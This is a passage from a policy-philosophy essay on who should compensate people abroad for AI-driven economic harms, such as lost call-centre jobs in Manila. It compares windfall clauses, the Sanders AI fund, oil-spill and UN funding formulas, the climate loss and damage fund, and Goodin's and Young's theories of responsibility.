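| Sanders bill | AI sales above $200 million a year | Half the company's shares | Existing shareholders | People in the United States |
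| OpenAI's fund | None set | None set | For governments and companies to agree | "Every citizen" |
| Anthropic's framework | US unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, or above past peaks | None set | Mainly the government, perhaps with levies on AI use | Americans |

The windfall clause works like an income tax with brackets. In its illustrative schedule, a developer gives away nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion, a developer with $100 billion in profits owes nothing and one with $2 trillion owes about $171 billion. The money could go to any country. But a developer with $1.2 trillion in profits would owe only about $11 billion, and the Philippine losses could happen long before any company earned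 that much.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, under which it capped its investors' returns and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent, which could have spent the money abroad. It dropped the cap in October 2025 and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares instead. Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to give away profits above a threshold. They suggest making such promises legally binding from the start, because a company that becomes very rich will have more reason to break them.

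Dennis and colleagues also consider sharing computing power or access to models. At January 2025 prices, a year of ChatGPT's $20-a-month subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Cash is more flexible. Governments could tax AI profits and spend the money on foreign aid, but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations aid target in 2023. A global fund might instead hold shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people abroad. These options would send money across borders, but no state or company has a duty to adopt them. Dennis and colleagues list economic growth, technological independence and geopolitical advantage as the usual motives for benefit sharing, but not compensation.

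The Sanders bill covers companies that make AI chips, run data centres, build robots or develop large models. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to a public fund, so that the fund owned half. Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's value. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this would pay for more than $1,000 per person. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. He admits that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to the same article. A company that had never made a profit could therefore have to give the fund half its shares without providing any money for the public. The bill would also give the public votes in these companies,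 which is a separate reason for supporting it.

Sanders justifies the bill with a version of the tree-of-knowledge argument. The bill's findings describe AI as built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", but the payments would go only to people in the United States. The bill could even transfer value from people abroad to Americans. An investor in Tokyo who owned 10 per cent of an American developer would be left with 5 per cent, and Americans would receive the other 5 per cent. The bill is unlikely to pass. If it did, companies or shareholders could challenge it as unconstitutional, according to a Congressional Research Service report described by IANS (2026).

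It would also miss most of the gain in the Philippine example, because the banks would keep their $45 million. OpenAI's proposed fund could at least invest in such firms, since a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* suggests that it hold shares both in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI. But if the fund bought the banks' shares at the market price, the banks' owners would give up nothing, and the cost would fall on whoever supplied the money. OpenAI leaves open who that would be, and *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

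OpenAI has also discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026). CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI was seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 for each American.

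Anthropic ties its policy proposals to workers' losses rather than to the gains from AI. With American unemployment around 5 per cent, it proposes giving Americans investment accounts, which might hold shares in AI companies. It considers levies on AI use only if unemployment passes its historical peaks. Anthropic intends its principles to be global, but these triggers depend on the American unemployment rate, so mass layoffs in Manila would not activate them. The company writes that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" but does not name a sum. The Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* points out that Anthropic has not promised any shares to the public. Anthropic has committed $200 million to research on AI and the economy and $150 million to a fellowship programme for American communities, according to an Associated Press report carried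 by WTOP.

### The oil pollution funds

Governments have already built a system for oil spills in which companies in one country pay for harm in another. By treaty, a tanker's owner is strictly liable for spill damage up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. If the damage is greater, or the owner cannot pay, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds make up the difference. Their main fund, set up under a 1992 treaty, brings the total to at most 203 million special drawing rights (a unit based on several major currencies) per spill, very roughly $280 million. After the tanker *Solar 1* sank off the Philippine island of Guimaras in 2006, this system compensated thousands of people who fished there.

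The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. Member governments report the tonnages, and the fund bills the companies directly. If the fund needs $20 million and these companies have received 1.5 billion tonnes between them, each owes about 1.3 cents a tonne, and a refinery that received 15 million tonnes pays $200,000. The refinery pays because it depends on a trade in which some tankers will sink, and tonnage is a rough measure of how much it depends on that trade. Nobody has to show that the refinery caused the spill or work out how much it profits from shipping.

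An AI fund could charge companies according to what they spend on AI services. The American banks would then pay as the refineries do, without anyone having to calculate their savings. Deciding whom to compensate would be harder. An eighteen-year-old in Manila whom no call centre hired can't point to a particular event, as the fishers of Guimaras could point to a spill. The United States stayed out of the 1992 fund and relies on a national one. If it stayed out of an AI fund too, the banks and the developer in the Philippine example could avoid the levy.

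## The view that those who can afford it should pay

Under the ability-to-pay principle, people should help remedy a harm according to what they can afford, whether or not they caused it or gained from it. Shue's 1999 paper also defends a version of this principle: when several parties must contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. This explains how to divide the costs among parties who already have a duty to contribute, but not why a dentist in Oslo has any duty to call-centre agents in Manila. The usual explanation is that people in serious need have a claim on anyone who can help them without giving up much.

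Need also explains why the principle applies regardless of who caused the harm. The patients harmed by the medical chatbot need treatment now, but its developer has closed, and a court might take years to decide who was at fault. A government with money can pay for the treatment this month and try to recover the cost later.

A second reason is that the same payment is a lighter burden for the rich. A levy of $500 takes 10% of the income of someone who earns $5,000 a year, but only 0.25% from someone who earns $200,000. Even if both paid 10%, the poorer person might have to take a child out of school while the richer one gave up a holiday. So most defenders want rates that rise with income, and no charge on the very poor.

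Finally, some costs have no surviving contributor who can pay them. The chatbot's developer no longer exists, most early emitters are dead, and some contributors are too poor to pay. If only contributors may be charged, the victims bear these costs themselves.

### Caney's hybrid

The obvious objection is that the principle lets wrongdoers off and charges people who did nothing wrong. Suppose two countries are equally rich, and developers in one of them release models without testing them. Testing would cost that country $40 million and prevent $60 million of damage. Under the principle, the two countries split the damage equally, so each pays $30 million. The careless country then pays less than the tests would have cost, while the other pays for damage it did nothing to cause.

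Caney's *Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged* (2010) answers this objection by combining two principles. Contributors pay first, except where paying would push them into poverty. Those able to pay then cover what Caney calls the remainder: harm from the emissions of the dead and the poor, and any climate change that humans did not cause. Caney also asks more of people whose wealth came about unjustly than of equally rich people whose wealth did not.

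If the chatbot's patients lost $50 million and the developer left $5 million behind, $45 million remains to be paid. It might have to come from just two equal fortunes, one made by selling stolen medical records and the other by running honest grocery shops. If the unjust fortune counts double, its owner pays $30 million and the grocer pays $15 million. Caney does not specify this or any other rate.

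Caney's hybrid restores the incentive to be careful only where contributors are identifiable and able to pay. In the case of ten years of reduced hiring in the Philippines, almost the whole loss might fall into the remainder that can't be charged to contributors, and the hybrid would then work much like the simple ability-to-pay principle.

### How the United Nations divides its budget

Governments already use a formula based mainly on ability to pay. Every three years the UN General Assembly sets a scale of assessments, which fixes each member's percentage of the regular budget. The calculation starts with each country's national income, averaged over recent years, and subtracts an allowance for foreign debt if the country is not rich. Countries whose income per person is below the world average then get a discount:

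counted income = national income × [1 − 0.8 × (world average − country's average) ÷ world average]

Countries with above-average income per person pay for the discount. In a simple example, the world has three countries with no debt and an average income of $10,000 a person.

| | Rich country | Middle country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 million | 400 million | 500 million |
| Income per person | $60,000 | $7,500 | $2,000 |
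| Share of world income | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of the budget | 72.4% | 24% | 3.6% |

The middle country's average income is 25 per cent below the world's, so the formula takes 20 per cent (0.8 × 25) off its income. The poor country's average is 80 per cent below, so it gets 64 per cent off. If the Assembly halved the rate in the formula from 0.8 to 0.4, the poor country's share would rise to 6.8 per cent. If it instead lowered the threshold for a discount from $10,000 to $5,000, the middle country's share would rise to about 32 per cent, because it would lose its own discount and have to help pay for the poor country's.

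The Assembly then limits each member's share to between 0.001 and 22 per cent, with a maximum of 0.01 per cent for each of the least developed countries. For 2025 to 2027 the United States pays the maximum of 22 per cent and China pays about 20 per cent. The United States has about a quarter of the world's income, so the ceiling gives a discount to the member that needs it least. Defenders of the ceiling say it keeps the organisation from depending too heavily on one government.

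### An index of responsibility and capacity

The UN scale takes no account of who caused anything. Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues (2008), in *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*, proposed a "responsibility-capacity index" for climate costs that does:

share of a country = *w* × *R* + (1 − *w*) × *C*

*C* is the country's share of the world's income above a threshold of $7,500 per person per year. *R* is its share of the world's emissions since 1990, excluding emissions associated with income below the threshold. The weight *w* is between 0 and 1, and Baer and colleagues set it at one half.

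They apply the threshold to individuals, so rich people in a poor country count. Suppose that in the middle country above, 40 million people earn $30,000 each and 360 million earn $5,000 each, while everybody in each of the other two countries earns that country's average. The 40 million each have $22,500 above the threshold, or $0.9 trillion in total. The rich country has $5.25 trillion above it and the poor country has none, so the middle country's *C* is 15 per cent.

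Now suppose that since 1990 the rich country has emitted 50 units, the middle country 40 and the poor country 10. In the middle country only 30 per cent of income is above the threshold, so only 12 of its 40 units count. In the rich country 43.75 of the 50 count. That makes the middle country's *R* 22 per cent, and with equal weights it pays 18 per cent of the bill. Its share under other choices would be:

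| Threshold | Emissions only | Equal weights | Income only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| $7,500 | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| $20,000 | 14% | 11% | 9% |

The threshold matters more than the weights here. A threshold of $7,500 roughly halves the middle country's share in every column and eliminates the poor country's 10 per cent share. The weights also made only a modest difference in the real figures for 2010. Baer and colleagues assigned the United States a 33 per cent share with equal weights, compared with 36 per cent on emissions alone and 30 per cent on income alone.

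For AI the weights could matter far more. The UN's scientific panel on AI put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. If those figures stood in for *R*, and the UN assessments for *C*, the United States would owe 22 per cent on capacity alone, about 49 per cent with equal weights and 75 per cent on computing power alone. China would owe between 15 and 20 per cent whatever the weights. (Computing power is a poor measure of harm, so these numbers mainly show how much a negotiator could gain by arguing about *w*.)

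### Technical skill and control of models

Money is only one kind of capacity. Norway could pay for a retraining programme in Cebu, but it could not delay the release of an AI model developed in California or change what the model does. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities as concentrated mainly in the United States and China, which leaves many countries dependent on technology they neither develop nor fully control.

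Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable systems, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. He added that the companies know far more than governments about how safe their models are.

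The parties that can prevent a harm may not be the ones that can pay for it. A sensible division would make developers and their home governments responsible for most of the prevention, and spread the cost of helping people adapt across all rich countries, including those with no AI industry. A poor country would have little responsibility for either, though it might still have to enforce basic rules at home. Malawi's minister complained to the Dialogue that countries like Malawi have to meet the same standards as richer ones but lack their scale.

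### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Governments divided responsibility in a similar way in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under its seventh principle, states have "common but differentiated responsibilities" because they have contributed differently to environmental damage. Developed countries also acknowledge a responsibility based on the pressure they put on the environment and on the technology and money they command. The principle combines contribution with capacity, as Caney and Baer later did, but without a formula. The United States formally stated that it did not accept any interpretation of the principle that would create obligations or liabilities for it.

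The climate convention of the same year applied the principle through two lists of countries. Countries on the first had to take the lead in cutting emissions, and those on the second, a shorter list of rich countries, had to provide money. The lists became outdated as China and several Gulf states grew much richer but were added to neither. The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the lists but kept a distinction between developed countries, which "shall" provide finance, and others, which it encourages to do so voluntarily. In 2025 the International Court of Justice used the principle to interpret states' climate obligations.

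Civil society groups have brought the principle to AI. In May 2026 the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition that campaigns for people in the Global South, asked for it to become a "ground norm" of AI governance. Its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) bases this demand on solidarity and on the need to redress the long-term effects of "extractivism", by which the Forum means taking labour, data and minerals from the South while the profits go elsewhere. The Forum and another network, the Global South Alliance, repeated the demand in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), just before the Dialogue opened.

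In *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, Lean (2026) explains how the two networks would apply this view. The networks argue that an unequal world economy has held back digital infrastructure and skills in developing countries, and that correcting this requires global commitments to support AI systems built and run locally in the South. They also want a public computing facility that researchers from developing countries could use.

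The networks divide the world into developed and developing countries, as the Rio Declaration did, but that division fits AI badly. The joint statement blames "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations", yet China has always counted as a developing country in the climate talks. If AI negotiators copied the climate lists, the country with the second-largest share of AI computing power would owe nothing. An index like Baer's would avoid this problem because it uses current figures instead of a list.

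### A duty or a voluntary contribution

Members of the G77, a large bloc of developing countries that usually negotiates alongside China, have defended differentiated responsibilities in climate talks for decades. In their statement to the Dialogue, the Group of 77 and China (2026) never used that phrase and asked for something weaker, "innovative voluntary financing options" to help developing countries build AI infrastructure, skills and institutions.

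This wording comes from earlier UN negotiations. IISD (2025) notes that the Secretary-General had already published a report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building. Senegal's minister told the Dialogue that the report proposed a global fund for AI, and Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported the idea. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, also supported it in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It went further than the G77 by arguing that technology transfer should be mandatory.

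A duty to pay sets who owes the money and how much, and it gives others grounds for complaint if the money does not arrive. Suppose the global fund needed $3 billion a year. If members had to pay on the UN scale, the United States would owe $660 million, China about $600 million and one of the least developed countries at most $300,000. If the United States paid nothing, it would be in breach. Under the UN Charter, a member that falls two years behind on its assessed contributions normally loses its vote in the General Assembly. If contributions were voluntary and the United States paid nothing, the fund would still be $660 million short, but the United States would not be in breach. Donors could also choose which countries and projects to support.

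Governments have accepted binding contributions before. Developed countries finance the fund that helps developing countries stop using ozone-damaging chemicals, and their shares follow the UN scale of assessments. The climate loss and damage fund, by contrast, relies on voluntary pledges.

A duty to pay does not guarantee payment. The United States has often been far behind on its UN dues, while a generous donor may give more than any formula would require. Calling a payment "voluntary" also means only that the law doesn't require it. The G77 could believe that rich countries have a moral duty to pay and still ask for voluntary money because it expects to get nothing more. But if it asks only for voluntary money, a donor can later present whatever it gave as generosity.

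Either way, the money would go mostly towards data centres, training and regulators, and would not compensate anyone who had lost a job. Pakistan's minister warned that the risks of displacement would fall on those least able to absorb them, but asked for investment rather than damages.

### What the Dialogue recorded

Delegations from 163 countries attended the two-day meeting in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the Co-Chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September.

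UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* identifies four areas of emerging convergence. The first is that AI could greatly help development if countries build capacity and do not merely get access. The second is that divides in computing power, data and skills persist, which makes sustained investment and international cooperation "essential". The third is that governments and companies must consider human rights, especially children's, throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four points specifies who should pay for the investment.

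In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions had asked the Co-Chairs to call for cooperation on liability, including how to trace harms to particular design choices and how to divide accountability among the many firms in an AI supply chain. That would have brought the contributor-pays principle into the discussion. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by legal scholars for EJIL: Talk!, identifies universal access to AI, along with the ability to govern it, as the theme most likely to produce commitments. It describes governments as divided over human rights and vague about peace and security. Access is probably the easier subject because governments can help provide it without admitting that they or their companies caused harm.

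AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. In Geneva, the US representative, Katie Strickland, was milder, saying that the administration wanted to share the benefits of American AI by spreading American technology across "partner countries". On security, she argued that only voluntary cooperation between government and industry is agile enough, because industry understands AI developments and government does not.

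If Strickland is right that developers have the most knowledge, they also have the greatest capacity to prevent harm, and on a capacity-based view they should have the heaviest duty to do so. That duty could still be mandatory, since a government can require a firm to test a model and report the results without understanding the model better than the firm does.

China joined the G77's request for voluntary financing. Its government says AI should bring equal opportunities and shared benefits to all countries. Later in July it hosted a conference in Shanghai where, according to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. China is in effect, though not formally, in the UN's second-highest assessment bracket, and it would be one of the main payers under almost any formula based on income or computing power. Voluntary financing lets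 it lead on AI cooperation without settling whether it is a donor or a recipient.

Business groups also offered to invest but accepted no duty to pay. The *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls on governments to put public money and public-private partnerships into energy, networks and data centres, and promises that business will keep investing. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Dialogue that 27 per cent of working-age people in the Global North use AI, compared with 15 per cent in the Global South, and that Microsoft was trying to invest in the missing infrastructure. A data centre in Nairobi might do more good than a small grant, but companies build data centres where they expect customers, and the countries with the greatest need may have the fewest customers.

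Governments will return to these questions at the Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a later one.

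## The view that duties follow vulnerability

The vulnerability principle combines a claim about who owes help (those whose choices another person's interests most depend on) with a claim about who gets help first (those most exposed to a harm and least able to cope with it). The people who depend most on a developer's choices can be different from the people who should get help first. A subsistence farmer in Malawi would have high priority for almost any aid, but little in the farmer's life depends on a developer in California. A translator in London may depend heavily on what that developer releases next, yet have savings and a right to benefits.

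### Goodin's argument

The claim that we owe help to people who are vulnerable to our actions comes from Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). Goodin starts with duties that hardly anyone disputes, such as those to our families, friends and clients. The usual explanation is that we took on these duties voluntarily, for instance by making a promise or signing a contract. Goodin thinks a better explanation is that these people's interests depend on what we do. An infant needs looking after even if nobody volunteered. Since strangers' interests can also depend on us, Goodin argues that anyone who accepts the familiar duties should accept duties to strangers too. These duties are stronger the more the strangers depend on us. Goodin uses this argument to defend the welfare state in an article from the same year, *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*.

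On this account, people are always vulnerable to particular others in particular respects. The call-centre agents in Manila depend on the American banks for their contracts, and on the Philippine government for an income if those contracts end. The banks might therefore owe them a year's notice, while the government owes them unemployment benefits.

A person can have this duty without having caused the danger. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog essay on Goodin's book, gives the example of an airline passenger who stops breathing. A doctor on board has a heavier duty to help than a philosopher who never learned resuscitation, although neither caused the emergency. The doctor has what Goodin calls a "special ability to help". The vulnerability view resembles the ability-to-pay principle but is more selective. Norway could afford to support the agents in Manila, but so could twenty other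 countries, and the agents don't depend on Norway specifically.

But dependence alone can't be enough, or the customers who left the bakery for a better one would owe it something. Goodin's examples are mostly people whose basic interests are at stake and who cannot protect themselves, such as infants, refugees and the very ill. If we limit the principle to such cases, what the banks owe depends partly on Philippine social policy, because an agent with good unemployment benefits is much less vulnerable to a bank's decision than one whose children will go hungry.

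### Who happens to be near, and who has left

Critics worry that the principle overburdens whoever happens to be near. If two of an ailing mother's three children move abroad, she depends mostly on the one next door, who could end up doing all the caring. The Philippine government is in a similar position, since only it can run a retraining programme in Cebu.

*Parental Responsibility*, another essay on the same blog, quotes Goodin's answer that somebody must look after a child, but society decides who and doesn't always choose the biological parents. Goodin also argues that when people depend on a group, its members have to organise a scheme to protect them. For example, the children abroad could pay for a nurse, and rich countries could pay for the programme in Cebu. This works well inside a family or a state, where somebody can assign the shares, but nobody has that authority between countries,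 so the burden tends to stay with whoever is nearest.

The principle may also excuse people who made others vulnerable. A bank might send all its calls to one Manila firm for fifteen years, so that the firm's agents learn no other trade, and then cancel the contract. The agents would then depend on their government, and the bank would appear to owe them less than before. A defender can reply that the agents were already vulnerable to the cancellation, so the bank owed them notice or severance pay and still does after it leaves. I find this convincing for a long-standing client, but less so for a developer that never dealt with the agents. Holding the developer responsible because it helped cause the loss would mean conceding, contrary to Goodin, that vulnerability is not the only source of these duties.

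### Measuring vulnerability

To decide who gets help first, somebody has to measure vulnerability. In 2001 and 2007 the UN's climate panel defined it in terms of exposure, sensitivity and the capacity to adapt. For a coastal town, exposure is how far the sea will rise, sensitivity is how much damage each extra centimetre does, and capacity is the town's ability to build walls or move. (Since 2014 the panel has treated exposure separately, so two indices of "vulnerability" may measure different things.)

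For lost work, one simple version is:

unrelieved loss = exposure × sensitivity × (1 − capacity)

Consider two countries with equal populations. The rich one has more jobs that AI could affect, because more of its people work in offices.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: workers whose jobs AI could affect | 60% | 30% |
| Sensitivity: exposed workers who lose their jobs | 20% | 40% |
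| Capacity: job losers who get adequate benefits or new work | 80% | 20% |
| Workers left with an unrelieved loss | 2.4% | 9.6% |

The rich country is twice as exposed as the poor country but a quarter as vulnerable. A fund that divided its money in proportion to the last row would give the poor country 80 per cent. Many indices average their components instead of multiplying them. If this index averaged exposure, sensitivity and the lack of capacity, the rich country would score 33 and the poor country 50, and the poor country would get only 60 per cent of the money.

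The multiplied version also gives governments an incentive to cut benefits. If the rich country cut its benefits until only 20 per cent of people who lost their jobs had adequate support or new work, its unrelieved loss would rise to 9.6 per cent and it could claim half the fund. A fund might avoid this by judging capacity by national income, which governments have no reason to reduce, rather than by what they choose to spend.

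### The IMF's AI Preparedness Index

The nearest thing to an official measure of capacity is the AI Preparedness Index, which the International Monetary Fund published in 2024 for 174 countries. It covers four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour-market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The IMF collects several indicators for each area, such as years of schooling, the share of people with social protection, and how well the law adapts to digital business. It rescales them so that they run from 0 to 1:

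score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If average schooling ranges from 2 to 14 years, for example, a country with 8 years scores 0.5. The IMF then combines the scores, weighting each area equally. Advanced economies average about 0.68, emerging economies 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32.

The index omits exposure, so a mostly agricultural country where AI threatens few jobs can still score low. It also measures readiness to use AI as much as readiness to cope with it. Fast internet connections raise a country's score, although they make it easier to replace workers with software. Social protection, which matters most to someone who has just lost a job, has little weight. If it were one of five equally weighted indicators in its area, a country that raised its social protection score from 0.2 to 0.6 would gain only 0.02 on the whole index. The index also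 leaves out whether a country depends on foreign models, and at least nineteen members of the United Nations have no score.

### Who can apply to the loss and damage fund

The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage, which governments agreed to create at the 2022 climate talks, helps developing countries with climate harm that they could not prevent or adapt to. Its rules base eligibility for money on vulnerability but do not require anyone to contribute.

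The rules in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-eighth session* (2024) open the Fund to developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" to climate change, without listing them. Rich countries wanted to restrict it largely to the least developed countries and small island states, according to the climate finance tracker Climate Funds Update (2026). Developing countries answered that vulnerable people live in all of them. The 2022 floods in Pakistan, which belongs to neither group, supported their case by affecting 33 million people.

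In practice, eligibility is very broad. FRLD (2026) announced that 119 countries applied in the first round. The Lowy Institute's *A climate loss and damage fund that works* points out that China, Indonesia and Brazil are eligible too, although all three are among the world's ten largest emitters.

As a compromise, governments guaranteed that the two groups rich countries had favoured, the least developed countries and small island states, would together receive at least half the money during the start-up phase. The Philippines hosts the fund's board but is in neither group, so it has no guaranteed share despite its exposure to typhoons. The Lowy Institute proposes raising the guarantee to 60 or 70 per cent. It would also reduce a country's entitlement as its emissions and national income rise, which applies the contributor-pays and ability-to-pay principles to the recipients.

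The Fund limits each request to between $5 million and $20 million, whatever the country's population. A $20 million grant would be worth about $2,000 per person in Tuvalu and less than 10 cents per person in Nigeria.

### What the Fund has received and paid out

By late 2026 the Fund had not paid any country, according to AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026). The figures below for unsigned and unpaid pledges are from July and come from the World Bank, the Fund's trustee, as cited in Palmuu's *Loss & Damage Fund* (2026).

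| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledges | $822 million |
| Pledges without a signed agreement | $197 million |
| Signed pledges not yet paid | $128 million |
| Money received | Just under $500 million |
| Money paid to countries | $0 |
| Money requested in the first round | $2.8 billion |

Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026) reports that the board has allocated $342 million to the first round, about 12 per cent of what countries requested. The board had expected to consider four projects in July, in Haiti, Jamaica, Nigeria and Ivory Coast, but it put off all decisions until December because most of the other requests had not yet been reviewed.

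In October the board earmarked $20 million for Nepal, where floods had killed more than 1,400 people in August. AFP's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million for Nepal* (2026) puts this at less than 0.5 per cent of the government's estimate of reconstruction costs. Nepal still had to submit a full proposal. A special request and pressure from other developing countries had moved it ahead of 119 countries already waiting, and nobody had compared its needs with theirs.

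### Why nobody admitted liability

The Fund grew out of calls for "climate reparations". In the negotiations, developing countries argued that contributions should follow the polluter-pays principle and the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. Rich countries denied any duty to pay for loss and damage, and admitting liability could also have exposed them to lawsuits with no obvious limit. The agreement therefore states that the arrangements "do not involve liability or compensation", and it makes contributions voluntary.

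This wording made a deal possible. It may also have made it easier for the United Arab Emirates, which counts as a developing country in the climate talks, to pledge $100 million, the same amount as Germany. But rich countries also rejected a proposal for the Fund to be able to provide at least $100 billion a year.

The Fund is short of money because it has no rule about who owes, which is not the fault of the vulnerability principle. The Fund applies only the principle's claim about who gets help first. It is an incomplete test even of that claim, because the board does not expect to approve a long-term system for dividing the money until 2027. The shortage has made the argument over shares worse. Climate Funds Update warns that allocation could break the unity of the developing countries, which hold a majority on the board.

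### What an AI fund would have to settle

Countries would probably have the same argument over rankings in an AI fund, but different countries would gain. If the fund copied the climate fund's guaranteed share, the agents in Manila would again be excluded. If it used the IMF's index, most of the money would go to very poor countries with few office jobs. Ranking countries by exposed jobs alone would favour rich ones. The Philippines would want a formula that combined exposure with capacity, while Malawi would do better under one that counted capacity alone.

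Data on AI harms would be weaker than data on climate harms, and even the climate fund's rules allow for limited information on impacts and repair costs in some countries. A government can count the houses a flood destroyed more easily than the people call centres would have hired or the freelancers who lost foreign clients they had found online. Slow harm, such as ten years of reduced hiring, also fits badly into an application with a budget and milestones. The Lowy Institute gives a climate example from the Marshall Islands, where salt from the rising sea is spoiling the coconuts that people eat and export.

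Some of the poorest countries would have no standing to claim. A country can apply to the climate fund because it belongs to a treaty. No comparable treaty covers AI, and a poor country may have no contract with a frontier developer and no court in which to sue one. Workers would be in an even weaker position. During the climate fund's start-up phase, communities cannot apply separately, and a national authority has to submit or endorse every request. If an AI fund worked the same way and the Philippine government preferred to ask for a data centre, the dismissed agents could not apply for income support themselves. Countries also need staff and money to write proposals. The climate fund has set aside $7.5 million to help with this, and an AI fund would need to do the same.

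### Data workers and miners

So far the vulnerable people have been those whom AI harms when it is in use. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, argue for including people who help to build it. Their complaint resembles the Global Digital Justice Forum's charge of "extractivism", but they focus on the workers, some of whom suffer low pay or trauma. Sahebi and Formosa use Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, which judges people's lives by what they can do and be, such as staying healthy or having some control over their surroundings.

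The capabilities approach can identify harms that employment figures don't measure. Suppose a woman in Nairobi labels violent images all day so that a model can learn to recognise them. She has a job, which may pay better than her neighbours' jobs, so she appears in the statistics as someone AI has helped. If the work leaves her unable to sleep, that loss still counts as a harm under the capabilities approach.

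Goodin's argument fits her case better than it fits the agents in Manila. The developer decides which images need labels and how much to pay the contractor who employs her, and it could insist on counselling. The case for miners is more complicated because, as Sahebi and Formosa accept, resource extraction is not unique to AI. Cobalt from a Congolese mine may also end up in phones and electric cars, so an AI fund that compensated every injured miner would pay partly for harm that other industries caused.

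A fund may be the wrong remedy for data workers. A developer that knows which contractors it uses can raise their rates and pay for counselling now, without waiting for a ranking of countries by vulnerability.

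## The view that everyone involved shares a duty to change the system

A developer that pays its data workers more may lose business to a rival that pays less, and its contractor in Nairobi competes with contractors in other cities. Iris Marion Young designed her social connection model for harms like these low wages, which continue because most people follow the normal rules of their trade. She argued that everyone whose actions help keep an unjust system going shares a duty to change it, even if they did nothing wrong. Young thought Goodin's approach turned such collective problems into private relationships between vulnerable people and their protectors, as Guljar explains in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame* (2026).

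### Young's sweatshop example

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) develops the model using the example of the clothing industry. Most sweatshop workers are female, some only 13 or 14, and they typically work ten to sixteen hours a day in busy seasons. Their wages are often less than 6 per cent of the retail price. Many companies stand between them and the customer. The American retailer J.C. Penney, for example, bought clothes from an American importer, which passed its orders to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a local contractor, who divided the work among factories and people sewing at home.

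Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. It holds a particular person or company responsible for harm their action caused, normally only if they acted freely and knew enough to deserve blame. (Even strict liability requires that they caused the harm.) Young accepts this model for a manager who breaks labour law or hires thugs to beat workers. But the factory owner can say that buyers will go elsewhere if wages rise, the exporter can say that the retailer sets the price, and the government can say that the jobs will move to another poor country. These excuses are partly true. Young also thinks punishing one owner changes little, because she expects two new factories to open for every one that shuts.

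The social connection model differs from liability in five ways. Finding one party responsible does not absolve the others. Normal background conditions, such as high unemployment, are open to criticism under the model, whereas liability is assigned for departures from them. The model is concerned mainly with the future, because the harm is still going on. Each person bears a share of the duty, although nobody can measure how large it is. People can meet the duty only by acting together, since one shopper's boycott will not change conditions in the factories.

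The model lets us question background conditions, and so distinguish the call-centre agents in Manila from the bakery that lost its customers. For Young, structural injustice exists when people's ordinary actions combine to put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while others gain power or wealth. One bakery's failure does not fit this definition, but the decline of call-centre work might if hundreds of thousands of people have nothing to fall back on and depend on foreign clients who can leave at short notice. The injustice would then be their exposure to that risk, even if no bank did wrong by switching. As under Goodin's principle, good unemployment benefits would weaken the agents' claim, however much the developer gained.

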